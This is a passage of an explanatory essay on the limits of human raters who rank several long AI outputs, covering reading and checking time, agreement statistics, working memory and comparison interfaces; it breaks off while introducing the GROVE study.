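# Human capacity limits when comparing many long AI outputs side by side

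## What a rater is asked to do

Developers of AI systems often find out what people want by asking a person, called a *rater*, to read a request and several responses to it, then put the responses in order from best to worst. This order is a *ranking*, and it includes every response. Each complete response is an *output*, whether it is two lines, a forty-page research report or a change to a large program. The number of outputs in one task is the *set size*, written k. When k is two, the rater only has to choose the better output, which is called a *pairwise comparison*.

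Like anyone, raters need time to read, forget the first text while they read the third, get tired, and often stop looking once something seems good enough. A rater with four short answers can overcome most of these limits by rereading everything.

Long outputs are harder to compare. Suppose a lawyer asks four AI systems whether a client can end a lease early, and a rater receives four ten-page memos. Memo A mentions a notice clause that memo B omits, but B explains the law better. To rank them, the rater has to notice the omission, which is hard to see, and decide how much it matters relative to clear writing. The rater then has to apply the same weighting to C and D, when the details of A have probably started to fade from memory.

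### Where people do this

The best-documented use of raters' verdicts is in training. A developer collects many human verdicts on pairs of outputs and trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model can score new outputs far faster than any person, and the developer adjusts the main system until its outputs score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the reward model learns it too.

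Experts make similar comparisons for benchmarks of professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, people compare finished work from their own occupations. Programmers now do this too when they use AI coding tools. Cursor's *Worktrees*, a documentation page for an AI code editor, describes a command that runs one job on several models at once, each in its own copy of the code. In the page's example, three models try to fix the same unreliable test. No changes reach the main copy until the programmer picks a winner. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement of a similar feature for its coding agent. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) gives the number of attempts as two to four.

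Picking the best of k outputs takes less work than ranking them all, because the rater doesn't have to order the rest, but a fair pick still requires looking at all k. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) described his own reviewing speed as the natural bottleneck when running several coding agents at once, though he had started doing so anyway.

Ordinary users also compare model outputs, though less formally. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMartini*, surveyed 383 people and found that 93% used two or more models concurrently. The respondents averaged 24 years old, so the habit is probably less common in the general population. The researchers then gave 19 people a website with four models side by side for a week. Those users made 1,893 queries and received 8,058 outputs, including retries, or a little over four per query.

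### Nine at a time

Early work on training from human feedback asked raters to compare pairs of outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed raters two summaries of a Reddit post and asked which was better. The summaries were meant to be shorter than 48 tokens, or about 35 words (a token is a word or a piece of one), so rereading them took almost no time.

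Two years later, OpenAI asked raters to compare more outputs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors rated between four and nine outputs per request to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. A rater first took the outputs one at a time, scoring each from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. A second screen then showed all the outputs together for the rater to rank. The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, though the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. They also capped outputs at 1,000 tokens, so even nine outputs totaled fewer than 7,000 words.

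Ouyang and colleagues give speed as the reason for the format, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. In a ranking of k outputs, each output stands above or below each of the other k − 1. Multiplying k by k − 1 counts every pair twice, so a ranking without ties contains

k(k − 1) / 2

pairwise verdicts. The reading grows in proportion to k, while the verdicts grow roughly with its square.

| Set size (k) | Pairwise verdicts | Verdicts per output read |
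|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 |

Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise verdicts. Collecting those verdicts as separate comparisons would mean showing raters 72 outputs instead of nine, so ranking appears cheaper for a developer who pays raters by the hour.

A ranking contains less independent information than the number of pairs in the table suggests. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, it follows that A beats C, so no one has to compare them. A rater who chooses comparisons well can rank nine outputs with 19 of them, and the other 17 verdicts follow from those. This redundancy caused a problem in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new verdicts less well. Each output appeared in as many as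 k − 1 pairs, so the model was in effect trained on the same material repeatedly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one request together.

Ranking the outputs in a single list avoids the repetition, but it cannot correct a misreading. If a rater skims one of nine outputs and puts it at the wrong end of the list, as many as eight pairwise comparisons will be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that a judgment taken from a ranking of nine outputs is as good as one from comparing just two. The InstructGPT results don't show whether this is true, because Ouyang and colleagues don't break down agreement between raters by set size.

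### What developers say they do now

Public accounts of current practice are sparse, and most describe small sets of outputs. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four outputs per request and explained their choices. The company used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants worked through 5 to 20 requests, so those who completed 20 read 80 outputs and supplied up to 120 pairwise judgments. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released data from that study in *CoVal* (2026) and ran a follow-up in which 982 people ranked three outputs at a time. Both projects were designed to study public values, and neither shows how OpenAI collects its routine training data.

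In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers but does not say how many outputs they compare at a time. *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code*, a 2026 news report, describes one project in which about 1,000 software engineers, hired through the data company Snorkel AI, give feedback on Anthropic's coding tool by comparing code from two models, spending roughly an hour on each task.

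Research papers also tend to have raters compare two outputs at a time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats two outputs per request as standard. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses the same method for long texts. Its 16 raters had to read two research reports in full, side by side, choose one with no option of a tie, and write down the main reason.

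In these accounts, developers and researchers show paid raters long outputs in pairs and reserve lists of three or four for chatbot answers. None of them gives reading time as the reason, although it is the obvious explanation. The exception is the programmer with four attempts at one code change, who has to compare four long outputs, usually without training in how to do it.

### Agreement and kappa

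The usual check on raters is agreement, meaning how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same verdict. For rankings, researchers generally first split each ranking into pairs of outputs. For each pair, Hitzig and colleagues compared every two raters who had both stated a strict preference, and counted how often they preferred the same output. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

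People also change their own judgments when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their pairwise comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same output in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a good part of what looks like disagreement between two people is inconsistency within each of them.

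Raw percentages flatter raters, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters judge 100 pairs, agree on 74, and each prefer the left-hand output half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If each rater instead picks the left-hand output 80 times out of 100, perhaps from habit, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 74 matches give a kappa of 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19.

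Ouyang and colleagues report agreement only as percentages. If their raters' choices split evenly between two options, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, well above chance but far from unanimity.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from chance, but not for agreement that comes from a shared mistake. Suppose one of the lease memos relies on a court decision that does not exist, and the citation is on page nine. Two raters who are impressed by the memo's confident opening and stop reading at page six will both wrongly rank it first.

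Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters thought well of a model's summaries but the researchers considered them fairly poor. For their own study, they wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. That agreement is about as high as could be expected, but it measures how well the raters had learned the researchers' standard, not whether the standard was right.

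In the InstructGPT study too, higher agreement between raters probably did not mean better judgment. The team screened its main raters, partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, and these raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who were not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Agreement can even rise as reading gets worse. If every rater goes by length, formatting or the first paragraph, the verdicts will match nicely.

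Measuring accuracy requires a standard outside the raters, such as a test the code must pass, a citation someone can look up, or an expert with far more time. Many requests have no such standard. On contested questions of value, like many of those Hitzig and colleagues put to the public, there may be no correct ranking, so disagreement among raters is better treated as information about people than as error.

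### Scalable oversight

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems with more important jobs would probably make subtler mistakes with greater consequences for safety. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided, in the hope that supervision can keep up as the systems improve. In one such method, a second AI model criticises an output so that the rater knows where to look. In another, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Developers can also break a large task into parts that a person can check, or use a *model judge*, an AI model that compares outputs in place of a rater, while people check a sample of its verdicts. All these methods still depend on human judgment at some stage, and often that judgment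 is a comparison of outputs.

### Direct evidence and analogy

Direct evidence about the limits of such comparisons comes from people who read and judged AI outputs, as the raters for Stiennon and Ouyang did. Most of it covers comparisons of two or three outputs, many of them short, though InstructGPT used lists of up to nine. The evidence on longer lists and longer sessions is mostly older and comes from comparable tasks involving search results, machine translation, surveys and exam marking.

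Some of these analogies are closer than others. Judges of machine translation have ranked several machine outputs side by side, which is nearly the same task, though usually with single sentences. People who scan search results also face a list of candidates, but the list is ordered, the entries are brief, and one good result is enough. Survey respondents who choose from a list of options have even less to read, and often there is no right answer to find. Examiners read long texts for hours, but they normally mark each script against a scale instead of comparing it with other scripts. If an effect appears in several of these settings, it very likely exists for AI outputs too, and in the same direction. Its size is much harder to estimate for someone comparing five forty-page reports, because hardly anyone has measured it.

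## How long a careful reading takes

A rater ranking four research reports of 3,000 words each has 12,000 words to read. At 238 words a minute, a measured average for adults reading English non-fiction, one pass takes about 50 minutes. If two of the reports are close and the rater rereads both, that adds about 25 minutes. Comparing the reports, checking whether their claims are true and writing down a verdict all take additional time.

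Nine such reports would take nearly two hours. If the four reports were split into six separate pairs, a rater who read both reports again for each pair would do 12 readings instead of four, which would take about two and a half hours.

### Where the reading rate comes from

The figure of 238 words a minute comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which averaged 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Textbooks and earlier reviews often gave 300, which Brysbaert found too high for most people. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so our four reports would take them 40 to 69 minutes. The participants were mostly university students reading in their first language, and nearly all the studies included easy questions after the reading. Raters working in a second language will probably be slower, by 10% and 17% in two of the reviewed studies.

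Harder texts also take longer. Brysbaert suggests a rough correction for English, based on word length:

expected rate = 238 × 4.6 / average number of letters per word

His own article averages 5.1 letters a word, which gives a reading speed of 215 words a minute. At that speed, the four reports take 56 minutes. But word length only approximates difficulty, and the reader's purpose affects speed far more. The slower rates below come from individual experiments that he reviews.

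| Kind of reading | Words per minute | Time for 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary non-fiction | 238 | 50 minutes |
| Difficult passages | 182 | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Careful reading of psychology texts | 122 | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| Studying a text to remember it | 54 | 3 hours 42 minutes |

In the 1931 careful-reading experiment, students who read slowly did better on later memory tests than students who read as fast as they could. Brysbaert attributes most of the slowness in such studies to going back over the text and connecting its parts, so the last two rows already include some rereading. A rater doesn't have to memorize a report, but does have to remember enough of the first one to compare it with the fourth. A figure between those in the second and third rows seems a fair guess for a conscientious ranking.

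Words per minute is a poor measure of reading speed for code because a reviewer follows a change from one file to another and can run the program instead of reading all of it. The engineers who compare code from two models for Anthropic's coding tool spend roughly an hour on each task, but that presumably includes running and testing the code.

Skimming is faster, but readers miss information. Brysbaert suspects that people who skim alternate between skipping stretches of text and reading others normally, so they would find a piece of information only if it falls in a part they read. This works well enough for finding out what a memo is about, but it is a bad way to find a single invented court decision in it.

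### Reading and checking

Even a rater who reads every word of that memo may not notice that the decision doesn't exist. To find out, the rater has to look it up, and reading rates don't include that time.

Checking an AI answer can take much longer than reading it. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) puts a legal expert's manual review of AI answers about contracts at an average of three to four minutes per question. One answer in the paper states in about 20 words that Florida law governs the contract, and cites the paragraph. Reading that takes five seconds, so most of the review time presumably goes to finding the clause and deciding whether the answer is right and complete. At three minutes a claim, checking 20 claims in each of four reports would take four hours, on top of the reading.

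The gap is smaller for research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also annotated each report's relevance, coverage and citations. The annotation added about 14 minutes per report, which is not much if a report cites dozens of sources.

A reader can save time by checking only the claims that could change the verdict. The model judge in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this when it compares research reports. If a claim matters to the comparison, the judge first looks at the pages the report cites, then runs a limited search if it needs more. A person could do the same, but would have to read closely enough to know which claims matter.

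To test the model judge, Wu and colleagues had one reviewer compare 80 pairs drawn from 128 different reports. For each pair, the reviewer gave an overall preference and a separate one on each of five dimensions, such as evidence and reasoning. If the reports averaged 3,000 words, reading each one once would take 27 hours. The researchers logged 623 million tokens of input to the models in their main evaluation, but not the time the reviewer spent. The model judge matched 69 of the reviewer's 80 preferences. This agreement is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reviewer read the reports closely or skimmed them.

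### More than an hour per comparison

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and paid experts in each occupation to take their time grading the results for a subset of 220 tasks. A grader received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, then ranked them and wrote detailed reasons. The main results compare a model's work with a human professional's. The graders weren't supposed to know which was which, but style sometimes revealed it, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

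Each comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first grading of a given task averaged 109 minutes. The professionals estimated that doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes, so a first review took about a quarter as long as the work itself. Part of the review time must have gone to understanding the request and the reference files, which a grader needs to do only once per task. Reviewing a second or third piece of work should take less time. If every review took as long as the first, reviewing four attempts would take 436 minutes, and the expert would save time by doing the task alone.

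Patwardhan and colleagues work through a simpler version of this trade-off. A professional asks a model for the work and reviews the result, then does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the job by hand

where w is how often graders preferred the model's work to the human's. For GPT-4o, w was 12.5%, and the total comes to about 464 minutes, an hour longer than not using the model at all. For GPT-5, at 39%, it is about 360 minutes, a saving of 44. A stronger model lowers the last term. The 109 minutes of review stay where they are, unless people decide to review less.

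Despite all this time, agreement between graders was not especially high. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders with the same verdict as full agreement, a win against a tie as half, and opposite winners as none. By that measure, agreement was 70.8%. The researchers did not correct for chance, but random guessing would score at least 50% under these rules, so a kappa-style correction would give at most 0.42. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they rated the model's version better 23% of the time.

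InstructGPT's raters agreed about as often as GDPval's graders, on much shorter texts. But GDPval's graders had harder material, often including spreadsheets or slides, and judged style and format as well as correctness, so the similar agreement doesn't show that their extra hour was wasted. Two experts can read a sales presentation carefully and still want different things from it. Measuring what the extra time contributed would require giving similar graders the same work and only ten minutes to do it.

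### Minimum times

Most projects can't spend an hour on each verdict, and some only exclude people who obviously didn't read. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) showed medical evaluators two answers side by side and dropped any rating made in under 10 seconds, which is enough time to read 40 words at the average reading rate. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) made reviewers of research ideas wait 45 seconds before they could start writing a review, enough time to read about 180 words.

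*JudgmentBench* (2026) limited evaluators of legal work to 20 minutes per evaluation, even if they felt a precise answer needed longer. Some evaluations included documents of more than 100 pages, but 20 minutes is enough to read fewer than 5,000 words.

### Half a minute per comparison

Judgments can be very quick when no minimum time is set. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) studied what makes a good hint for a student stuck on a programming exercise. For each of four pieces of real student code, they collected 20 hints from language models and five from experienced teachers. Volunteer Java educators then saw two hints at a time, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one. Each educator made about 31 choices, all for the same piece of code, and received no detailed criteria.

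Brown and colleagues then estimated how the average time per choice depended on the combined length of the two hints. The last column below gives the time needed to read both hints at 238 words a minute.

| Words in the pair | Estimated time to choose | Time to read both |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 200 | 31 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 300 | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 400 | 41 seconds | 101 seconds |
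| 500 | 46 seconds | 126 seconds |

The educators had enough time to read the shortest pairs in full, but only about a third of the time they needed for the longest. Each additional 100 words added only three to five seconds, which would mean reading at least 1,200 words a minute. Brysbaert cites an earlier review of speed reading that found rates above 1,000 words a minute impossible without a severe loss of understanding.

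Brown and colleagues accept that the educators probably didn't read most hints in full, but give three reasons why the verdicts may still be sound. The first is that the hints were repeated. Thirty-one choices meant 62 hints on screen, drawn from a pool of 25, so a typical hint appeared two or three times. An educator who read each hint once and recognized it afterwards would read only about 40% of the words. For a 500-word pair, that is 200 words, or about 50 seconds, which is close to the observed 46. This leaves no time for thinking, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, but it could explain most of it. The times also fell during the session, from about 75 seconds for the first choice to around 20 by the end, as they would if the hints were becoming familiar.

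Their second reason is that educators are practiced at skimming complex text. This is plausible, and teachers who have seen hundreds of stuck students may well know where to look, but that experience only helps them find the kinds of fault they expect.

The third is that a hint can be too long for a struggling student, and an educator can see that without reading it. The best hints ran to between 80 and 160 words, which fits this explanation, but the results would look much the same if the educators had marked down hints they hadn't finished. Brown and colleagues found no sign that the faster judges disagreed more with the other judges. That is some reassurance, although judges who all reject long hints on sight will also agree with each other.

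These explanations are weaker for the four research reports. A rater normally sees each report for the first time and can tell little from its length alone about whether its conclusions are right. Skilled skimming is the explanation that applies best, but it is also the most likely to miss a buried error.

### When time stops rising with length

Machine translation offers a much larger set of timings. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people score the output of competing translation systems. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares the 2019 and 2020 rounds, which together produced more than 26,000 scores for whole documents. Annotators scored one translation at a time, from 0 to 100, rather than ranking systems side by side.

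In the 2019 round, annotators saw one translated segment at a time, usually a sentence, next to its source. They could not return to a segment after scoring it. After the last one, they saw the whole document and gave it a single score. In the 2020 round, the whole document was on one scrolling page, with each source sentence beside its translation, and annotators scored both the segments and the document there. The new layout raised the average time for a 200-segment task from 66 minutes to 111.

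In 2019, annotators spent more time on the document score as documents got longer, up to about 20 segments, after which the time levelled off. In 2020 it kept rising. Grundkiewicz and colleagues think the levelling off may be a sign of cognitive overload, meaning that annotators had more text than they could hold in mind. They suggest that people faced with a lot of unaligned text may have given up and entered a "safe" score. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. For long documents in 2019, the document score followed the annotator's own segment scores less closely. Agreement between annotators on those documents also stopped falling and ended up higher than in 2020, which would be expected if many of them were choosing similar middling scores.

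The flat curve has a simpler explanation, however. The 2019 annotators had already read and scored every segment by the time they reached the document score, so they had no need to read the document again. The timings suggest that they never did, even when it was short. They spent 12 seconds on the document score on average, enough to read about 48 words. If a segment has 20 words, a document of 20 segments takes about 100 seconds to read in one language. The plateau therefore marks, at most, the length beyond which annotators stopped spending extra time looking back, not the length at which they stopped reading.

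Overload could still be the explanation, since the simpler one doesn't account for the weaker link with the segment scores. But the two rounds used different documents and translation systems, and Grundkiewicz and colleagues made the comparison after the fact. They say a firm answer would require testing the same annotators and documents under both layouts.

A flat curve is more informative when raters see the text for the first time. Suppose raters spend six minutes on a pair of reports whether it contains 1,000 words or 10,000. Six minutes is enough to read about 1,400 words, so an average reader must have left most of the longer pair unread. The curve can't show which parts raters read, or whether the rest would have changed their minds. If one report is plainly off the subject, two paragraphs may be enough to judge the pair. The same average can also come from a few raters who read everything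 and many who hardly read at all, so individual raters' times are more useful than the curve.

A long reading time doesn't prove that someone read carefully either. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, people reading difficult passages said their minds had wandered 42% of the times the experimenters asked. They read more slowly when this happened, and understood less. In another, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes at home, with no difference in comprehension. Many paid raters also work at home, and the timer on their screen keeps running when they are interrupted.

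## Working memory and comparison across texts

A rater can read four reports attentively and still be unable to rank them, because reading is only one part of comparing them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, break the comparison of two outputs into steps. The rater has to understand the request, read both outputs, find passages that deal with the same point, decide which passage is better in each case, and combine those preferences into one verdict.

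Matching passages become harder to find as texts get longer. A 3,000-word report has about 150 sentences of 20 words each, so two such reports contain 150 × 150 = 22,500 possible pairs of sentences, of which perhaps a few dozen matter. Doubling the length of both reports doubles the reading but quadruples the possible pairs. Raters don't check every pair, because headings and common sense rule most out, but they can easily miss a contradiction when its two halves are ten minutes of reading apart. Omissions are even easier to miss. If lease memo A mentions a notice clause and memo B doesn't, someone who reads B first has no particular reason to think of the clause until they read about it in A.

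### What "about four" means

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, as when carrying a digit in mental arithmetic. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at 7 ± 2 chunks. A chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, such as a digit, a word or a familiar phrase. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to 4 ± 1. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the duration of the contents as only 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them.

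Psychologists still disagree about what Cowan's figure means and whether working memory has a fixed number of places. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the figure applies when people get as little help as possible from long-term memory and from grouping items together. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes one view that people store about four items precisely and lose the rest, and another that they can store any number of items, but each additional one makes all of them less precise.

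Both theories allow for a person to compare more than four documents. The limit of four applies to chunks, and a single 3,000-word report contains far more than that. A rater can compress a report into a label such as "thorough but badly written", and can probably remember four such labels easily, but the label doesn't record whether the report included the notice clause. Expertise helps, because a property lawyer may recognize a whole argument as one familiar unit where a layperson has to follow every step. Because the documents stay on the screen, a rater who takes notes and goes back to the text can compare nine reports, given enough time.

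The kind of information people lose as the load grows may matter more to a rater than the exact number of items they can hold. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, ran two experiments with 20 students each. Two to eight words appeared one after another in a row of boxes. A second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one box, and on most trials the student had to pick the word that had been there from a set of options. Students made more mistakes on longer lists, and in nearly all the extra mistakes they chose another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word belonged in which box.

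These results also show how much the estimate of "about four" depends on assumptions about guessing. Researchers often calculate the number of remembered items, K, as

K = N × (p − g) / (1 − g)

where N is the length of the list, p is the share of correct answers and g is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose someone sees eight words and then picks the right one 60% of the time from eight options, four from the list and four new. If people who forget the answer guess among all eight options, g is 1/8 and K comes to 4.3. If they can rule out the new words, as Oberauer's students mostly could, g is 1/4 and K is 3.7.

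A rater who makes the same kind of mistake as Oberauer's students remembers that one of the four memos warned about the notice period, but credits the wrong memo. If the rater remembers which memo gave the warning 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among the four, they credit the wrong one in 0.4 × 3/4 = 30% of cases. Oberauer's error rates don't carry over to raters, who hold impressions for many minutes and so rely far more on long-term memory than his students did. But four answers to the same request are very similar, which should make them easy to mix up.

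### Twenty impressions

A rater who scores the four lease memos on five qualities has 20 impressions to hold in mind or rebuild by rereading. Two memos would produce 10, and nine would produce 45.

| Memo | Legal accuracy | Completeness | Sources | Clarity | Practical advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
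| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A rater can fill in the table row by row, finishing memo A before opening memo B. The rater then reads each text only once, in order. But they score A before seeing the other memos, and their standard for a 4 may have shifted by the time they reach D.

A rater comparing four memos on five criteria can take one criterion at a time, checking the sources in all four memos, then the clarity of all four, and so on. The rater then has only four impressions to compare at once, formed close together in time, but has to open each memo five times, which makes 20 visits instead of four. This works well for cameras or apartments, where a seller can list price and size in a table. In a memo, the evidence about legal accuracy may be spread over ten pages. Long texts therefore probably lead raters to judge one memo at a time, even though taking one criterion at a time would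 be easier on their memory.

In interviews by Shi and colleagues for the LLMartini project, people who compare chatbot answers said they first browsed the overall structure of the answers and then looked for similarities and differences. About 63% said three to five models were enough for their needs. Some software sorts the content for users. *Evalet* (2025), for example, extracts fragments from many outputs and groups them by criterion, so that users can compare the outputs one criterion at a time.

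People also skip some of the information when they compare options. In a 1976 experiment, John Payne tracked which facts people looked up when choosing an apartment. They tended to look up the same facts about both apartments when there were two, but when there were more, they ruled some out after seeing only part of the information. In 1988, Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people under severe time pressure also looked at less information and shifted towards comparing options on one quality at a time. In their computer simulations, such shortcuts saved a lot of effort with little loss of accuracy for some choices.

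In the lease example, memo A is the best if the five qualities count equally, but a rater who takes the shortcut of starting with clarity and discarding anything below 3 eliminates A and ends up choosing B, even though every score in the table is right. Payne's participants could look up another fact in a moment, while a rater may have to read for several minutes to find another fact about a memo. Raters are therefore presumably more tempted to discard early, which is one reason to expect more errors as k grows.

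### Matching passages across a screen

Educational psychologists have found that students learn less from a diagram when its explanation is printed elsewhere on the page, which is called the split-attention effect. The students have to hold part of the diagram in mind while they search for the matching text, and that uses working memory they need for understanding. Putting the labels on the diagram itself helps.

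A rater comparing two outputs side by side may have to hold a passage from one in mind while searching for the matching passage in the other, as when one memo discusses notice on page two and the other on page seven. Listing outputs one below another is probably worse. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, a study by Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), a participant complained that scrolling up to the first of nine emails meant losing sight of the ninth. Others, who compared two sets of 25 answers, forgot what they had concluded about one model while scrolling to the other.

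The split-attention effect is an imperfect analogy for comparing memos. A diagram may make no sense without its explanation, while each memo is complete in itself, so the extra load arises only when the rater starts comparing. The effect is a good reason to put matching passages next to each other, but it doesn't establish how much that would improve accuracy.

### Ten answers with no extra load

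If comparison strains working memory, people should find ten outputs harder work than one. Researchers usually measure how demanding a task feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration. For example, participants in *TreeReader* (2025), a test of software for reading academic papers, answered "How mentally demanding was the task?" on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

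Other studies score each of the six items from 0 to 100 and average them. In *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a tool for programmers, mental demand averaged 30, physical demand 20 and the overall score 21. Averaging can hide a large change in one item. If comparing ten outputs raised mental demand by 30 points and left the other five items unchanged, the overall score would rise by only 5.

Ratings on the questionnaire do rise with harder material. Participants in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reported more mental demand after complex chatbot dialogues than after simple ones. Those who recalled more also tended to report more demand, though the correlation was weak (0.13). A positive correlation makes sense if the ratings partly reflect how hard people tried.

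Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, gave the questionnaire to 19 people at their university. Each participant first answered one question unaided, such as whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. They then saw a single GPT-4 answer to the same question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same color, in an order that varied between participants. They had up to two minutes for the single answer and four for the ten without highlighting. Reported load did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so any differences could be due to chance.

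Ten outputs may still be harder to judge than one. Swoopes and colleagues think the load can't be the same for someone who truly engages with all ten. They suggest that participants may not have read closely enough to feel the difference, or that the study was too small to detect it. The reading was also light. One question was a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother, and the ten answers to it in the paper total about 480 words, or two minutes of reading. Participants had already thought about the question, and no one asked them to rank anything.

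In the interviews, some participants with factual questions checked whether the ten answers agreed, and took agreement as a sign that the model was reliable. This reduces the load because the reader has to remember only one thing from each answer, but it can fail badly. The correct answer to the puzzle is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers begin by naming Keira, although two of those eight go on to reach Clarissa. A reader who tallied opening sentences would have chosen Keira. The participants who saw the puzzle did notice the disagreement, and several trusted the model less because of it.

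*EvalAssist*, a small study by Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), suggests that the material can affect workload more than the number of outputs on screen. Fifteen practitioners wrote criteria for a model judge and answered three NASA-TLX items after each task. They reported a higher load for article summaries than for questions about company policy, but their ratings did not differ significantly between scoring outputs one at a time and comparing them in pairs. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two methods.

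### Accuracy or comfort

Several research groups have built displays that do part of the matching for the reader. LLMartini merges what several models agree on and colors the passages that only one of them wrote. When Shi and colleagues tested it on 18 people, the average NASA-TLX workload score was 40.6, against 59.7 when the same people switched between browser tabs, and tasks took 2.6 minutes instead of 3.4. Some users said that merging long outputs lost details, which sent them back to the originals. A task ended when the user was content with the combined answer, and no one checked the quality of that answer, so the test doesn't show whether LLMartini leads to better judgments.

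Gero and colleagues compared a plain list of AI outputs with a system that highlights sentences that share words and appear at a similar point in different outputs. In their study of 24 students, the highlighting made no significant difference to the students' success or speed when they chose and edited one of nine emails. The students could read all nine in a few minutes, so they may not have needed help.

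In the second, harder task, students looked at 50 answers, 25 from each of two models, and listed as many differences between the models as they could. They listed more with the new system, but also spent 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8. The extra time may explain part of the gain, and the researchers didn't check whether the differences were real. Reported load was no different, even though the students had produced more. Similar NASA-TLX scores therefore don't show that two groups did the same amount of work, which is another reason to be careful with the ten-answer study.

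Shi, Cheng and colleagues tested DxHF, a system that uses GPT-4 to split two outputs into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar ones. They measured accuracy as agreement with earlier raters, using labels from a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected. Random choices would match these labels half the time. In the experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs with DxHF and five without it. Their choices matched the labels 66.3% of the time with the system and 61.6% without it, and each choice took 18 seconds longer on average with the system. The gain in accuracy was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, when the researchers left out people who said they were certain.

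A follow-up with 36 people tested which features helped. Of the 108 judgments made with each version, 72 were correct with the full system (66.7%), 71 without the links (65.7%) and 68 without the fading (63%). Removing the links, which address split attention, lowered the count by only one, so this is weak evidence that alignment improves judgment. The evidence that people like alignment is somewhat better, because participants rated the full system as more useful than the version without links.

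People can also prefer a display that makes them less accurate. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a system that draws many outputs as a single graph, in which shared words merge and each output is a path. The paper compares GROVE with a plain list in three experiments.

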